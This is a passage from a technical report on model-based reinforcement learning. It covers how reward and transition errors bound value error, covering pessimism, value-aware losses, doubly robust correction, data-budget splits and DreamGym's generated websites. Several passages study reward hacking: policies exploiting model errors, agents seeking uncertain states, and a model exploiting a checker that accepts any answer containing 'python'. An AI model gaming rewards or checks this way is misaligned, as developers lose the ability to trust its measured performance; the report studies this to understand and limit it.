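The reward in HALT also has to be low enough. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends uncertain rollouts with a reward of zero from then on, whereas MOReL is often used with a large negative reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, zero is the worst possible outcome, so both designs discourage the agent from entering uncertain states. But if a task gives a reward of −1 per step until the agent finishes, ending early with zero reward avoids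 further penalties, so the agent may learn to seek out states where the model is uncertain.

D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots, allows a rough comparison of these methods. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The averages below cover the same 12 datasets. The last column gives scores on a single dataset, in which half the recordings come from a fully trained Hopper policy.

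| Method | What it does where the model is uncertain | Average score | Hopper, half expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the recorded actions | Uses no model | 25.1 | 111.9 |
| MBPO | Nothing | 23.5 | 56.0 |
| MOPO | Subtracts a penalty | 36.7 | 23.7 |
| MOReL | Ends the rollout | 64.4 | 108.7 |

MOPO beat MBPO on 11 of the 12 datasets, so the penalty usually helped. On the remaining dataset, MOPO scored less than half as much as MBPO, and copying the recordings scored highest. The scores for MOReL come from a separate paper with different tuning and fewer training runs, so the gap between the two pessimistic methods doesn't reflect only the difference between penalties and hard stops.

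Other experiments come closer to testing the mechanism. When Kidambi and colleagues trained policies without a safeguard, performance in the real environment often fell after a few hundred updates, as we would expect if the policies were exploiting the model's errors. With HALT, performance kept improving almost steadily, and the policy's value in the pessimistic model never rose much above its value in the real environment. Yu and colleagues tested whether a pessimistic agent can go beyond its data. They trained agents on recordings of a running cheetah robot but rewarded jumping instead. The best recorded episode scored 1,809 under the new reward, while MBPO reached 2,971 and MOPO reached 4,017.

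These results are from 2020, and some researchers have since questioned whether pessimism is needed. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), whose version of the simulation lemma covers policies with memory, uses long rollouts and no explicit penalty. In principle, an agent with memory can do without pessimism by training in many models that all fit the data and learning to infer from its observations which model is closest to the real environment. This requires at least one model to be roughly right. If the models differ in the reward, the agent must also observe real rewards, and a deployed agent may never see a human's judgement of its work.

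These benchmark results are evidence that pessimism limits exploitation of the dynamics model. They provide little evidence about reward errors, because the reward in these tasks is a simple function of the robot's movement and control effort.

### Fitting the transitions that change value

Unlike pessimism, value-aware model learning changes what the dynamics model learns. Standard training penalises every error in predicting the next state, but in the simulation lemma's identity, dynamics errors affect the value only through γ(P − P̂)V. A warehouse robot's model may use most of its capacity to predict shadows on the floor, which don't affect any delivery. A value-aware loss penalises the error in the expected value of the next state instead of the error in the state itself. Janner and colleagues credit *Value-Aware Loss Function for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Farahmand, Barreto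 and Nikovski, 2017) with building the value function into model learning.

Grimm and colleagues introduced value equivalence, the exact version of this idea, in 2020. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same Bellman update for every pairing of a policy and a value function from those sets. Dann and colleagues have a similar aim when they train simulators to prioritize accuracy in sensitive regions over overall accuracy.

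Training the dynamics model with a value function reduces the transition term directly, by allowing errors only where they have little effect on value. But the model then depends on that value function, which changes as the policy improves. The value function also usually comes from the learned reward, which may be wrong.

To see what a wrong reward does, let V be the policy's true value and V_R̂ its value under the real dynamics and the learned reward. Suppose value-aware training succeeds, so that |(P̂ − P)V_R̂| is at most δ everywhere. The error that matters is the one measured with V, and it satisfies

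|(P̂ − P)V| ≤ δ + 2ε_Pε_R/(1−γ)

The second term is a product of the reward and transition errors and arises in the same way as the bound on the interaction term for a fixed policy.

With ordinary training, a small ε_P keeps this product small. At ε_P = 0.01, ε_R = 0.05 and γ = 0.99, it is 0.1 per step. Value-aware training doesn't penalize prediction errors that leave V_R̂ unchanged, so ε_P can be large. If ε_P is 1, with the same ε_R and γ, the product is 10 per step.

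Suppose a reward model gives the same score to intact and damaged parcels. Both outcomes then have the same learned value, so a dynamics model that predicts "intact" after every action has a value-aware loss of zero. If someone later corrects the reward model, the agent still can't learn to handle parcels carefully, because the dynamics model has never learned which actions damage them. A dynamics model trained to predict the next state would have learned this.

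Value-aware learning protects against reward errors only if the value functions used in training include the true one, or something close to it. Training with several plausible reward models would help, since the dynamics model would then have to predict everything that affects the value under any of them. Adding an ordinary prediction loss also limits the effect of reward errors, but the model then uses some of its capacity on irrelevant details like shadows.

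### Correcting the model with real outcomes

Another approach is to keep the model and use real records to estimate the error in the value it predicts. The records come from an older policy, which visited states at different rates, but weighting the records can correct for this. If the new policy π makes 30% of its visits to the loading dock and the old policy made 10%, each record from the dock should have a weight of 3.

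Let w(s, a) be the correct weight, ŵ(s, a) the estimated one, and Q̂(s, a) the model's value for taking action a in state s and then following π. A doubly robust estimate starts from the model's value and adds a correction:

estimate = V̂^π + (1/(1−γ)) × average over records of ŵ·[r + γV̂^π(s′) − Q̂(s, a)]

The records must follow the old policy's discounted visit distribution, and they should be separate from the data used to fit the model and the weights. For a given state and action, the square bracket averages b = R − R̂ + γ(P − P̂)V̂^π, the combined one-step error from the real-visit identity. If the weights were correct, the correction would equal the whole value error. The bias that remains is

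V^π − expected estimate = (1/(1−γ)) × average over records of (w − ŵ)·b

In doubly robust estimation, the bound on the bias is a product of the weighting error and the model error. If either error is zero everywhere, the estimate is right on average, however large the other is, which gives the method its name. Halving both errors cuts the bound to a quarter.

Suppose policy π makes half its visits to the delivery desk, where the real reward is 0.9, and half to the loading dock, where it is 0.3. At γ = 0.99, the policy's value is 60. The two models' combined error is zero at the desk, but at the dock it is an overestimate of 0.2 per visit. The estimated weights are also slightly wrong, putting 45% of visits at the dock instead of 50%.

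| Estimate | Predicted value | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 70 | 10 |
| Weighted real rewards only | 63 | 3 |
| Model with weighted correction | 61 | 1 |

When both models are wrong about a fixed policy, the product of their errors is an extra term alongside their separate effects. In this correction, the product replaces the separate effects, so multiplication helps. The correction covers reward and transition errors together because b contains both. It needs no scores for hallucinated states beyond those already in V̂, since every record comes from the real environment.

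Weighting requires real data that cover the new policy's behaviour. If the old policy never visited the dock, no finite weight can replace the missing records. Even with full coverage, the estimate can be very noisy. The simplest way to weight a whole episode is to multiply together the ratios of the two policies' action probabilities at each step. If the new policy always takes an action that the old policy took half the time, a matching ten-step episode has a weight of 1,024, and on average only one episode in 1,024 matches. Weighting by visits, as above, avoids this product but requires an estimate of the visit ratios.

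The recorded reward r also has to be the true reward. If a learned judge R̂ scored the records, R̂ appears on both sides of the comparison and the reward error cancels out of b. The correction then removes the dynamics error but not the judge's bias. To correct both, people need to label at least a sample of the real outcomes.

Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, adds that the records support conclusions about a new policy only under further assumptions about how the old policy chose its actions. Suppose a human dispatcher sent robots to the dock only after seeing that it was clear, and the records omit this check. The dock will look safe in the data, so even the corrected estimate will be too high for a robot that goes there at any time.

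A doubly robust estimate is meant to evaluate one policy chosen in advance. If training searches many policies for the highest corrected value, the optimizer's curse applies again, because the search favors policies whose corrections are too high by chance. Evaluating the selected policy on a fresh set of records avoids this bias.

### Asking people which prediction is realistic

When new recordings are expensive or dangerous to collect, people may still be able to see that a prediction is wrong. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, use such judgements to repair the dynamics model. An annotator compares two short rollouts and picks the more physically realistic one. The probability that the annotator picks rollout A over rollout B is modelled as

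Pr(A preferred) = logistic(ℓ(A) − ℓ(B))

Here ℓ is the log-probability that the dynamics model assigns to a rollout, and the logistic function turns the difference into a probability. Training adjusts the dynamics model to make the annotators' choices more likely. Preference training for reward models has the same form, with the predicted reward in place of ℓ.

The wording of the question people answer when comparing rollouts affects whether the reward model reinforces dynamics errors. In one example, a maze agent reaches its goal in three steps by passing through a wall, while a realistic route takes seven. If people are asked which rollout does the task better, they may choose the shortcut, and a reward model trained on that answer would reinforce the dynamics error. They would reject the shortcut if asked which rollout is more realistic.

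In the experiments, the human annotators were replaced by a program that knew the true next state and always preferred the prediction closer to it. On four small puzzle games, models trained from scratch on a million of these labels had errors similar to or lower than those of models trained on 1,000 recorded transitions. On a 5 × 5 sliding puzzle, the error was 0.01 with the labels and 0.66 with the transitions. Each label is a single choice between two predictions, which carries much less information than the correct next state.

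RENEW reduces the number of labels needed by collecting labels for states where the predictions of an ensemble of dynamics models differ. The table compares it with choosing the starting states uniformly.

| Test | Labels | Before repair | Uniform choice | RENEW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding puzzle, 3 × 3 (error) | 100,000 | 1.32 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle (error) | 100,000 | 0.038 | 0.043 | 0.026 |
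| Maze, 5 × 5 (correct transitions) | 1,600 | 83.8% | 89.7% | 96.5% |
| Maze, 20 × 20 (correct transitions) | 1,600 | 87.9% | 93.2% | 94.9% |

On Sokoban, uniform questions made the model worse because some updates overwrote transitions it had already learned. On the largest maze, the difference between the two methods is too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

Repair reduces transition error where annotators can spot it, but these gains are in average accuracy, and an agent that finds one remaining gap in a wall can use it on every trip. RENEW may never select that gap for annotation if every model in the ensemble predicts that the wall is open. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty and left the link to practical offline training for future work, so their experiments don't show how much real value the repair would preserve. They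 also haven't yet tested repair with human annotators, who make mistakes and can't see the true next state.

The method can reduce the number of hallucinated states that the reward model has to score, but it doesn't repair the reward model. Talvitie's training on generated states instead improves the scores that hallucinated states get. Correcting a wrong score for a realistic state requires a separate label. An annotator could give both labels for the same pair of rollouts by saying which one is more realistic and, if both are plausible, which one does the task better.

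## Which of the two models deserves more data?

A warehouse robot records a transition every time it moves, but finding out whether its parcel arrived undamaged may require a person to open the box. Data for the dynamics model and data for the reward model therefore cost different amounts, and a developer with a fixed budget must decide how much of each to buy. Timor and colleagues derive the split that minimises their bound on the value error.

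### Splitting a budget

They assume that each error falls as a power of the number of samples:

ε_dyn = A_d·N_dyn^(−α)

ε_R = A_r·N_rew^(−β)

Here N_dyn is the number of recorded transitions and N_rew the number of reward labels. The constants A_d and A_r and the exponents α and β come from fitting curves to data. A transition costs c_dyn, a label costs c_rew, and the total budget is fixed.

The next step is to substitute both curves into their lemma for smooth dynamics and rewards. Both terms of the lemma contain the factor 1/(1−γ), which doesn't affect the best split. That leaves

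M·A_d·N_dyn^(−α) + A_r·N_rew^(−β), with M = γL_r(1+L_π)/(1−γL_f(1+L_π))

The multiplier M is how much a unit of dynamics error counts relative to a unit of reward error.

At the best split, the last dollar spent on transitions lowers the bound by as much as the last dollar spent on labels. Otherwise, moving a dollar from one to the other would help. The method of Lagrange multipliers writes this common reduction per dollar as λ:

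α·M·A_d·N_dyn^(−α−1) = λ·c_dyn

β·A_r·N_rew^(−β−1) = λ·c_rew

Multiplying each line by its own sample count turns the right-hand sides into λ times the money spent. Spending on each model should therefore be proportional to its exponent times its remaining term in the bound. Dividing one line by the other gives the theorem:

N_dyn/N_rew = (α/β) · M · (c_rew/c_dyn) · (ε_dyn/ε_R)

The errors on the right depend on the sample counts on the left, so this is an equation to solve. If both exponents are 1, the solution is

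N_dyn/N_rew = √(M·A_d·c_rew / (A_r·c_dyn))

### Costs, smoothness and horizon

In this case, if labels become 100 times as expensive, the best number of transitions per label rises only tenfold. The developer buys fewer labels per transition but spends a larger share of the budget on them.

M depends on how long errors last. With L_r = 1 per metre, L_f = 0.9 and a policy that always takes the same action, M is 4.7 at γ = 0.9 and 9.1 at γ = 0.99. A longer horizon favours collecting transition data because the predicted state has more time to drift. If L_f is 0.5, errors fade quickly, and the same increase in γ raises M only from 1.6 to 2.0.

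The same derivation works for the linear bound in total variation distance, where M becomes γ/(1−γ). M is then 9 at γ = 0.9 and 99 at γ = 0.99, so the second horizon factor in the simulation lemma is also a reason to collect more transitions.

The exponents have two opposing effects. When the two terms of the bound are equal, the model that learns faster should get more money, because its data reduce the bound more. But its error soon becomes small, and spending should then shift to the slower model.

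### How fast each error falls

To estimate the exponents, Timor and colleagues built a synthetic environment from two neural networks with random, frozen weights. One computes the next state, a list of 12 numbers, and the other computes the reward. They trained new networks to imitate each of them on seven dataset sizes from 2,000 to 200,000 samples, with 100 runs per size. The fitted curves are

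ε_dyn = 0.34·N_dyn^(−0.11)

ε_R = 90.4·N_rew^(−0.96)

Halving the dynamics error takes about 545 times as much data (2^(1/0.11)), while halving the reward error takes about twice as much. The first figure is very uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for the dynamics exponent, 0.09 to 0.13, gives a range of about 210 to 2,200 times. It is also an extrapolation, because the datasets differ in size by only a factor of 100, over which the fitted dynamics error falls by 40% and the fitted reward error by 99%.

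Suppose we take these curves at face value, with M = 9.1 and labels that cost ten times as much as transitions. The theorem then gives these splits:

| Transitions | Labels | Transitions per label | Labels' share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 960 | 10 | 49% |
| 100,000 | 3,500 | 28 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 13,100 | 77 | 12% |

As the budget grows, most of the extra money goes to transitions, although each one reduces the bound only slightly. In the second row, the dynamics term of the bound is still about 25 times the reward term. At the best split, the next dollar would reduce the bound equally whether spent on transitions or reward data, but nearly all the remaining error can still come from the model that learns slowly. At that point, a better dynamics model may be worth more than additional data of either kind.

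Timor and colleagues suggest that rewards are easier to learn here because a reward is one number and a state is twelve. Another possible cause is that the dynamics network may be unable to represent the true dynamics. The true dynamics end with a tanh function, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1, but the learned network lacks this step. The reward network has the same form as the network it imitates. If the dynamics network can't represent the true dynamics, its error approaches a floor, and no amount of data will halve it. The power law also fits the dynamics errors less well (R² of 0.954, against 0.997 for rewards), as expected if the curve were flattening out. Adding the missing tanh and repeating the experiment would test this explanation.

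The ninefold gap between the exponents does not hold generally. Timor and colleagues also fitted curves for 30 linear-quadratic control problems, where the dynamics exponents ranged from 0.97 to 1.05 and the reward exponents from 0.99 to 1.08, so halving either error takes about twice the data in those problems.

Evidence from larger models is indirect. *Scaling Laws for Pre-training Agents and World Models* (2024) fitted scaling laws to a set of training runs, then used them to predict the best model and dataset sizes for a run with ten times the compute. An 894-million-parameter model agreed well with the prediction, so such curves can extrapolate, at least for prediction loss. For rewards, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a larger reward model. A formula based on the square root of a logarithm fitted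 the results well, but those results measure the reward gained by optimising against the learned model, not ε_R.

The fitted curves also use mean squared errors, whereas the lemma uses the largest errors, unsquared. Taking square roots of the mean squared errors halves both exponents, so halving the root-mean-square distance between predicted and real states would take about 300,000 times as much data, and halving the root-mean-square reward error would take about four times as much. These figures still describe average errors, and the largest error may fall more slowly or not at all.

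### Testing the ratio

The theorem minimises an upper bound on the value error, so its split is best for the real value error only if the bound weights the two errors correctly. Timor and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the value changed when they perturbed the dynamics or the reward. When they replaced the Lipschitz constants in the formula with these measured sensitivities, the median discrepancy between predicted and realised ratios was about 5% on 18 problems with nonlinear value functions.

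With the Lipschitz constants themselves, the formula set the number of transitions too high in all 30 linear-quadratic problems, by a median factor of 1,968. Replacing L_f in the lemma's dynamics coefficient with the measured sensitivity reduces that coefficient by a median factor of only 2.4, so most of the overshoot must have another source. It may come from L_r, the steepest slope of the reward anywhere in the region, because a quadratic reward is nearly flat around its peak, where a good controller would keep the system most of the time.

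An overshoot this large would greatly increase the combined error. Suppose both exponents are 1 and the best split is half the budget on each model. If M is 2,000 times too large, the solved ratio is too large by a factor of √2,000, or about 45. Labels then get 2% of the budget, and the combined error is about 12 times the minimum. If M is 9 times too large, labels get 25% and the combined error is only a third above the minimum. A rough estimate of M is therefore good enough, but worst-case constants may not provide one. Measured sensitivities would give a good enough estimate, although Timor and colleagues warn that they may be impractical to obtain at scale.

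### Noise averages out and bias does not

So far, we have assumed that all labels are equally accurate. In practice, a developer can often choose between cheap, less accurate labels and expensive, more accurate ones. The better choice depends on whether the errors in the cheap labels are random noise or bias.

Independent label errors that average zero only make REINFORCE's updates more variable. With K rollouts of H steps and noise variance σ², the extra variance is at most

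σ²·H·W²/(K(1−γ)²)

where W² measures how strongly the policy's action probabilities respond to its parameters. Doubling the number of rollouts halves this bound.

Now suppose the labels have a systematic bias b(s, a). Let B be the total discounted bias that the policy expects to collect. The mean squared error of the update is then

(variance of the update from one rollout)/K + |∇B|²

where ∇B is the gradient of B with respect to the policy's parameters. More rollouts shrink only the first term. The bias term |∇B|² is zero if B is the same for every policy, but if a judge overrates long answers, every update pushes the policy towards longer ones.

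Noise in the reward labels averages out over rollouts only if each rollout gets new labels. If a reward model is fit to the noisy labels instead, its errors stay fixed during policy training, and reducing them takes more labels, not more rollouts.

Language models provide evidence on both kinds of error. In Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, the reward comes from an automatic checker that marks each answer right or wrong. Even random mistakes do not average zero here, since a right answer can only lose credit and a wrong one can only gain it. If the checker accepts a share ρ₊ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ₋ of right ones, the average reward is

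ρ₊ + (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋) × true reward

Right answers still score higher on average as long as the factor in brackets is positive. In one experiment covered by the survey, the rewards were reversed for 40% of the questions, which makes the factor 0.2. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics test, against 75.9% with correct rewards. (This tolerance varies. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% reversed.)

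Systematic mistakes in the reward can be far worse than random ones. When a checker for arithmetic problems accepted any answer containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with correct rewards. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't exploit it.

If a developer knows the two error rates, a correction can cancel the effect of random mistakes on the average reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) subtracts ρ₊ from each reward and divides by 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.2, a reward of 1 becomes 1.29 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.14. The average reward is then 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In tests with these rates, results with the correction came close to those from training with correct rewards. The correction assumes that mistakes depend only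 on whether the answer is right, so it can't correct for a trigger like "python".

### Cheap labels or accurate ones

For zero-mean noise, Timor and colleagues choose the label with the lowest c·σ²(c), where c is the cost in dollars of labelling one rollout and σ²(c) is the noise variance left at that cost. A budget of D dollars pays for D/c rollouts, so the extra variance is proportional to c·σ²(c).

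Suppose a crowd worker labels a rollout for $1 with a noise variance of 0.16, and an expert labels it for $10 with a variance of 0.01. Price times variance is 0.16 for the crowd worker and 0.10 for the expert, so the expert is the better buy. If the expert charged $20, the expert's product would be 0.20, and the crowd worker would be the better buy.

Averaging labels from several independent crowd workers doesn't change the product of variance and cost. Sixteen workers match the expert's variance but cost $16, so the product is still 0.16. If some noise remains at any price, the cheapest labels always have the lowest product.

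However, the rule leaves out the variance from the rollouts themselves, which also falls as the number of rollouts rises. Let v be that variance for one rollout, in the same units as the noise. With $1,000, the total variance is (v + 0.16)/1,000 for the crowd and (v + 0.01)/100 for the expert. The expert's total is lower only if v is below about 0.007. In most realistic tasks v is far larger, so cheap labels are the better choice more often than the product implies.

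Bias can reverse this conclusion. If the crowd workers also overrate long answers and |∇B|² is 0.001 in the same units, buying more rollouts won't reduce that error. The crowd may still be the better choice on a small budget, but beyond some budget the unbiased expert is always better.

Learned judges pose a similar choice. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), training reached a best validation reward of 0.900 with correct rewards, 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. Each figure comes from a single run, and the comparison doesn't show whether noise or bias made the smaller judge worse.

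### Learning the dynamics before the reward is known

A developer can also buy the two kinds of data at different times. In Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, an agent first explores without any reward, and must then find a good policy for whatever reward function it receives, with no further data. Their method has four steps:

1. For each state and time step, invent a reward of 1 for being there and 0 for everything else. Train policies on it, so that they learn to reach that state.
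2. Collect rollouts with a random mixture of all these policies.
3. Estimate the transition probabilities by counting.
4. When a reward function arrives, plan with it in the estimated model.

Some states are almost impossible to reach under any policy. The method can't learn their transitions, but it doesn't need to, because they contribute almost nothing to any policy's value.

With enough data, the model's value is within ε of the real value for every policy and every reward function at once, including a learned reward with scores between 0 and 1. For episodes of H steps, the total value error is at most ε + H·ε_R, where ε_R is the per-step error in the learned reward. The bound has no interaction term because the dynamics are accurate enough even for the wrong reward.

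This accuracy requires more data. With S states and A actions, Jin and colleagues' method needs on the order of H⁵S²A/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms and lower-order terms. They also prove that any such method needs at least about H²S²A/ε². Learning for a single known reward takes about H²SA/ε², so preparing for every possible reward takes about S times as many episodes. With one known reward, the model only has to predict the average value of the next state accurately. An unknown reward might depend on any pattern in the next-state probabilities, so the model has to learn the whole distribution.

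A developer who can list the candidate rewards in advance needs much less data. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) shows that learning good policies for several known reward functions multiplies the number of episodes needed for one by only about the logarithm of the number of functions. With 1,000 states and 100 candidate rewards, that factor is about 5, compared with 1,000 without the list, ignoring constants and other logarithms.

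Jin and colleagues remark that learning the reward is typically not the statistical obstacle, since exploration visits every important state often enough to learn its reward. This is true when the agent observes the reward on each visit. When a person has to supply the labels, the number of labels matters separately from the number of visits.

*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) combines reward-free exploration with a small number of questions to a human. After exploring, the learner repeatedly picks the recorded state and action where the reward functions that fit the answers so far differ most, and asks whether the action was good or bad. The number of questions grows roughly as H·d², where d measures the complexity of the possible reward functions. Apart from logarithmic factors, it doesn't depend on the complexity of the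 dynamics or on how close to optimal the policy has to be. The paper cites a practical system that used between 100 and 1,000 questions for about a million environment steps.

The learner needs so few questions because the true reward is either 0 or 1. It only has to find out which answer the human gives more often, and a rough estimate is enough for that when the human is right clearly more than half the time. In a state where the human is usually wrong, the learner will settle on the wrong reward, and asking more questions won't correct it.

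## What do the bounds say about agents trained in generated worlds?

Some generated worlds consist entirely of text. Web agents (language models that operate websites) are hard to train on real sites because pages load slowly, some actions can't be undone, and someone has to reset the site between attempts. In *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) replace the site with a language model that writes the next page and decides whether the agent has completed its task. They also prove a version of the simulation lemma with both reward and transition errors, so we can compare their theorem with their results.

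### A website that a language model writes

The DreamGym system uses a single "experience model" for both dynamics and reward. At each step, the model receives the current page, the agent's action, the history so far, the task, and a few similar steps retrieved from a buffer of past experience. It generates reasoning, followed by the next page and the reward. The reward is 1 at the final step if the agent has completed the task, and 0 otherwise. Pages are short descriptions instead of HTML. For example, a shop page is a list of its products and buttons.

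Chen and colleagues train the experience model on recorded trajectories. They have a stronger language model explain why each action led to its result, then fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model to reproduce the explanation and the next page. The training loss has no separate term for the reward, so the reward's accuracy depends on what the model learns from the explanations.

The experience model also invents new tasks by varying the ones that the agent solves only some of the time. It finds these by the variance of the reward over several attempts, which is highest when half of them succeed. (An inconsistent judge produces mixed results too, so this rule may also favour tasks whose rewards are unreliable.)

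The agents learn with standard methods such as GRPO, which runs several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives success rates in the real environments, averaged over three language models. WebShop is an imitation online shop, ALFWorld is a set of text-based household tasks, and WebArena contains working copies of several kinds of website.

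| Training | Real steps used by the agent | WebShop | ALFWorld | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded actions | 20,000 | 33.3% | 67.2% | 6.3% |
| GRPO in the real environment | 80,000 | 64.4% | 72.0% | 6.5% |
| GRPO in the experience model | 0 | 63.8% | 66.5% | 11.7% |
| Experience model first, then real | 5,000 | 72.5% | 74.4% | 11.6% |

The figure of zero includes only the agent's own steps. The WebShop experience model learned from 3,600 recorded trajectories, or roughly 36,000 steps at a typical length of about ten steps each.

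On WebShop, training in the generated shop worked about as well as training in the real one. On ALFWorld, training in the generated environment did worse than training in the real one for all three language models, and on average no better than imitation. The most useful combination on these two benchmarks was training in the generated environment followed by a little training in the real one.

The WebArena result warrants more caution. With the smallest language model, the agent completed 22 of the 165 test tasks instead of 12. Chen and colleagues write that success rates on WebArena exceed 30%, but their results range from 9.1% to 14.5%, so the 30% can only be a relative improvement. The real-environment baseline was also weak. They could run only four sessions at once, some trajectories failed to execute, and WebArena's own checker misjudged some tasks. Part of the advantage may therefore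 come from replacing a training environment that worked badly.

### How much the theorem guarantees

In this report's notation, their bound for a fixed policy is

|V − V̂| ≤ (ε_R + 2γV_max·ε_P)/(1−γ)

where V_max is the largest possible value. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, V_max is 1. Suppose that the rewards are always right, the dynamics model misplaces 1% of the probability at each step, and γ = 0.99. The bound is then 2 × 0.99 × 0.01/0.01 = 1.98. This exceeds 1, the largest possible error, so the theorem guarantees nothing here and can't be the explanation for DreamGym's success.

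Using the range of values in the proof, instead of twice the largest value, halves the bound to 0.99. The overlap argument halves it again, to about 0.50. The error reaches this limit if, for example, an agent is stuck on a page forever but the experience model has a 1% chance at every step of predicting that the task is complete. The real value is 0 and the predicted value is 0.50.

Chen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a policy update. If training in the model changes π into π′, then

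V^π′ − V^π ≥ G − 4γV_max·δ/(1−γ)² − 2(ε_R + 2γV_max·ε_P)/(1−γ)

G estimates the improvement inside the model, based on the states that the old policy visits there. The δ term accounts for the new policy visiting different states, where δ is the largest KL divergence between the two policies at any state. The last term contains the value error bound twice, once for each policy.

For the same errors, the last term alone is 3.96. Certifying a gain of 10 percentage points would require ε_P below 0.00025, or one misplaced transition in 4,000, even with perfect rewards and a negligible δ. With a perfect model, it would still require δ below about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶. The theorem assumes that the training method enforces a limit on δ at every state, but GRPO's soft penalty only discourages large changes.

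The theorem also doesn't match the system, because the proof compares two policies in one fixed model, while DreamGym's generated world changes during training. DreamGym keeps adding generated rollouts to the buffer from which the experience model takes its examples, so a false success in the buffer could lead the model to generate more of them.

These bounds are consistent with training having succeeded, since an upper bound on the error can be far above the error itself. Training probably succeeded partly because the episodes are short. Over 10 steps, a 1% transition error can change the success rate by at most 9.6 percentage points. GRPO may also work despite some large value errors. If the experience model wrongly labels every attempt at a task a success, all the attempts get the same reward, so the error doesn't favour any of them.

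The table gives real success rates. To test these explanations, one would need to compare them with the success rate that the experience model predicts for each trained agent.

### Does the generated page have to match the real one?

Chen and colleagues conclude from their theorem that a synthetic environment needs accurate rewards and transitions consistent with the domain, but not an exact reconstruction of each state. The theorem doesn't support this as stated, because its transition error is the total variation distance between distributions over whole next states. Suppose the real shop always lists a red shirt above a blue one and the model always lists them the other way round. The two pages are different states, so the distance is 1, the same as if the model always left out the "Buy" button.

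Shortening the pages helps a little, because menus and HTML tags that the description omits can't cause a transition error. Errors in anything the description keeps still count.

The simulation lemma's identity gives better support for the claim, because it counts only a transition error's effect on the expected value of the next state. Swapping the shirts has no effect on an agent that reads the whole list, while a missing "Buy" button can reduce its chance of success to zero. So the generated page can differ from the real one as long as it has the same value. Whether it does depends on the policy. If an agent always buys the first product, the order of the shirts decides whether it succeeds.

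The experiments show that the quality of the experience model matters. Without the written reasoning, success fell from 63.9% to 55.8% on WebShop and from 13.3% to 7.3% on WebArena. The language model GPT-4o also rated 100 sampled trajectories from 0 to 2 on criteria such as consistency and hallucination, and its ratings showed more hallucination when the reasoning was missing. But removing the reasoning can damage both rewards and transitions, so these results don't show which errors matter most. Chen and colleagues state that a little data is enough to make both ε_R and ε_P very small, but ratings of whole trajectories can't confirm this.

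A direct test would be to train agents in deliberately corrupted versions of the experience model. One version would shuffle details that don't affect the task, another would occasionally change the result of an action, and a third would flip the final reward. The results would show which errors agents can tolerate.

### One judgement at the end of an episode

DreamGym's theorem allows a reward error at every step, but many tasks need only one judgement, after the last action. Lee and colleagues prove their bound for such a case, with a program that runs in H stages and gets a score at the end. An agent's episode under a fixed policy has the same structure, so the proof carries over:

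1. The real and the generated episode start in the same state. At each step, the model's own error adds at most ε_sim to the total variation distance between their state distributions, and passing both distributions through the same real dynamics can't increase the distance that is already there. After H steps it is at most min{1, H·ε_sim}.
2. The judge scores the final generated state. Its error there changes the expected score by at most ε_eval.
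3. The true reward lies between 0 and 1, so its average over the generated final states differs from its average over the real ones by at most the distance from step 1.

Adding the last two contributions gives the bound quoted earlier:

|V − V̂| ≤ ε_eval + min{1, H·ε_sim}

Suppose the judge is off by at most 0.05 and the transition error is 0.5% per step. Over 10 steps, each error adds 0.05 to the bound. Over 200 steps, the dynamics term reaches 1, the whole range of possible values. The overlap argument gives a tighter bound, because the two episodes still share 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, of their probability at the end. This limits the value error to 0.65. A perfect judge would lower that limit only to 0.63, while halving the transition error instead would lower it to 0.42.

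The reward error enters only once if the judge has only one chance to make an error in each rollout. *WMPO* (2025), which trains robot policies inside a video model, uses a classifier that scores short clips of the generated video and counts a rollout as a success if *any* clip scores above a threshold. If each of 50 clips had an independent 1% chance of a false positive, 39% of failed rollouts would count as successes. Neighbouring clips look alike, so their errors are probably correlated and the real figure would be lower. Still, a low error rate per clip isn't enough, and the threshold has to be set according to the error rate over the whole rollout. DreamGym has a similar weakness, because its experience model outputs a reward at every step.

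### Predicting the outcome without the run

If the dynamics error grows with every simulated step, one could try to predict the result without simulating any steps. Lee and colleagues propose this for agents that write machine-learning programs. Such an agent must choose which candidate programs to keep, and running one can take hours. The proposed "world reward model" takes the task and the programs as input and outputs the probability that each program would score highest. It learns from the results of real runs and doesn't predict anything that happens during a run.

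Lee and colleagues' main argument is that a world model computes its prediction from the same task description and code that a direct predictor can read. Unless the world model gathers new evidence, for example by running part of the program, it can't add information about which program will win. The best possible direct predictor is therefore at least as good as any such world model. This compares ideal predictors, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that working through a run step by step may be easier for a real network.

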